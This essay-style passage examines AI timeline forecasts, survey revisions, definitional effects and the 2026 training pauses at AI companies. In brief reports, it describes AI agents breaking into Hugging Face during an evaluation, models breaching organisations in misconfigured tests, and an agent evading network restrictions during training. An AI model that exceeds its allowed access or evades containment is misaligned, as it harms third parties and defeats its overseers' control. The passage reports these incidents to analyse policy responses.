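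Even after a question's deadline passes, the outcome may provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent. If he doesn't, someone who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should favour the superforecasters by only 52 to 48, because the experts will have given 91 per cent to the right answer and the superforecasters 99 per cent. If he does, the same person should favour the experts by 9 to 1.

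Open Philanthropy tried to get around the shortage of answers by commissioning questions with a range of deadlines. The 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Researchers can use these questions to test whether the same people stay accurate as the deadline gets longer, but even the longest deadlines are much sooner than the dates in most AGI forecasts.

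### How the survey dates moved

The AI Impacts surveys show how researchers' expectations have changed, though nobody can score the forecasts yet. They cover "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The latest round, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the results alongside the earlier ones. The table also includes dates from a separate question about when machines could take over every occupation.

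| Survey year | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of all occupations being automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues give the change between 2022 and 2023 as 13 years, although the rounded dates in the table are 12 years apart. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

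All three revisions moved the date earlier. If researchers had been making full use of what they knew, surprises should have moved it later about as often as earlier. This suggests they kept underestimating progress, but there were only three revisions, and each survey reached a different group of people. About 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

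According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap between the last two columns is so large. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because the question is about when occupations could be automated, whether or not any employer does it.

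Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the answers changed from 2022 to 2023. Wording probably didn't cause that change, though, because AI Impacts says in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that the questions were nearly identical in both years. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that expectations have changed than of when such machines will arrive.

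Two polls from 2026 show how much AGI forecasts depend on the definition and the respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The poll defined AGI as AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That should be easier to reach than AI that does every task, yet the date is eight years later than in the AI Impacts survey. In October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a looser definition, and 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

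The institute has had trouble with wording too. It revised its first panel report after a critic found an error involving the framing of a question, according to comments under its post *Introducing LEAP*.

### What led companies to pause in 2026

Sarma and colleagues claim that "policy did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". They wrote this in early 2026, after AI systems had passed professional examinations and reached the top of the scale on tests meant to stay difficult for years. They also say that decision makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows what difference a decision would make.

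The pauses later that year mostly support them. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

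In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered most work involving tools with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press connected it with incidents from the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). The accounts disagree about the cause, but both describe the pause as a response to something that had already happened.

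One decision by OpenAI fits the pattern less well, because it responded to what a system might be able to do. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level on the company's scale of cyber danger. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). But the pause came less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without the attack.

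These were also decisions by companies, which can stop a training run in a day. The decisions don't show that governments respond faster to incidents than to capabilities.

The calls for slower progress relied more on expectations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He argued that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, which matters mainly because of where it could lead. In their July 2026 statement, the economists also relied on a forecast, but they did not call for a slowdown.

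Amodei's essay had some effect. Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to do the same. But the essay appeared after a summer of incidents, so nobody can tell how much of the response its argument caused. Researchers were also divided. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly, although a sample of 103 is too small to support firm conclusions about the field.

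Forecasts may have helped OpenAI prepare its response to the uncertainty about Astra, and the incidents may have created the pressure to use it. OpenAI could respond partly because it had already defined a critical level and decided that a system at that level would need stronger controls, which required anticipating the danger.

### Forecasts that change the future

One objection to making forecasts more influential is that they could speed up the race they describe. Suppose two companies each plan to test a new system for a year. A widely read forecast then convinces both that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. Each cuts its testing to six months because it expects the other to do the same. The systems arrive sooner and are less safe, and the forecasters appear to have been right. Gordon Moore called his own forecast, Moore's Law, "more or less a self-fulfilling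 prophecy".

Sarma and colleagues point out that shared expectations can help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation, while pessimistic forecasts about progress may reduce investment or make people complacent. They add that forecasters and AI companies often belong to the same social circles, so many of them could make the same mistake.

Forecasts are harder to score when they change decisions. Suppose forecasters say there is a 60 per cent chance of a serious accident next year, which would be correct if companies changed nothing. The companies then tighten their controls, the chance falls to 10 per cent and no accident happens. The forecast now looks poor, although it may have prevented the accident. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional on what companies do, but then nobody can score it if the companies act differently. The 2026 pauses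 make *AI 2027* hard to score for the same reason. If AI progress falls further behind the scenario, the original estimate may have been too fast, or companies may have slowed down because of warnings and incidents.

Sarma and colleagues reply that planners need scenarios more than dates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could similarly prepare for several possible courses of AI development. They also suggest basing each kind of policy on a different signal. Governments should take security measures when a dangerous capability first appears, but can adjust help for displaced workers as jobs and wages change. The Hugging Face attack supports the advice on security, since the harm occurred during testing and a government that waited for widespread use would have acted too late.

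Lifland defends detailed scenarios on similar grounds. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working things out in detail is valuable even if the particular story is unlikely. A story with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of being right about all of them. It can still raise a question that a planner would otherwise miss, such as who has the authority to stop a training run at night.

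Scenarios still carry the risk of encouraging a race, however. An official who reads a vivid story about competition with China might decide to compete harder, even if the story has no dates in it. Governments also still need dates for planning. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government can't wait for job losses before it starts.

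If a government needs four years to prepare help for workers, it needs to know the chance that they will need that help within four years. A median date doesn't provide this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2027, although their median date was 2047. A government that took their answers seriously would have had to start preparing immediately.
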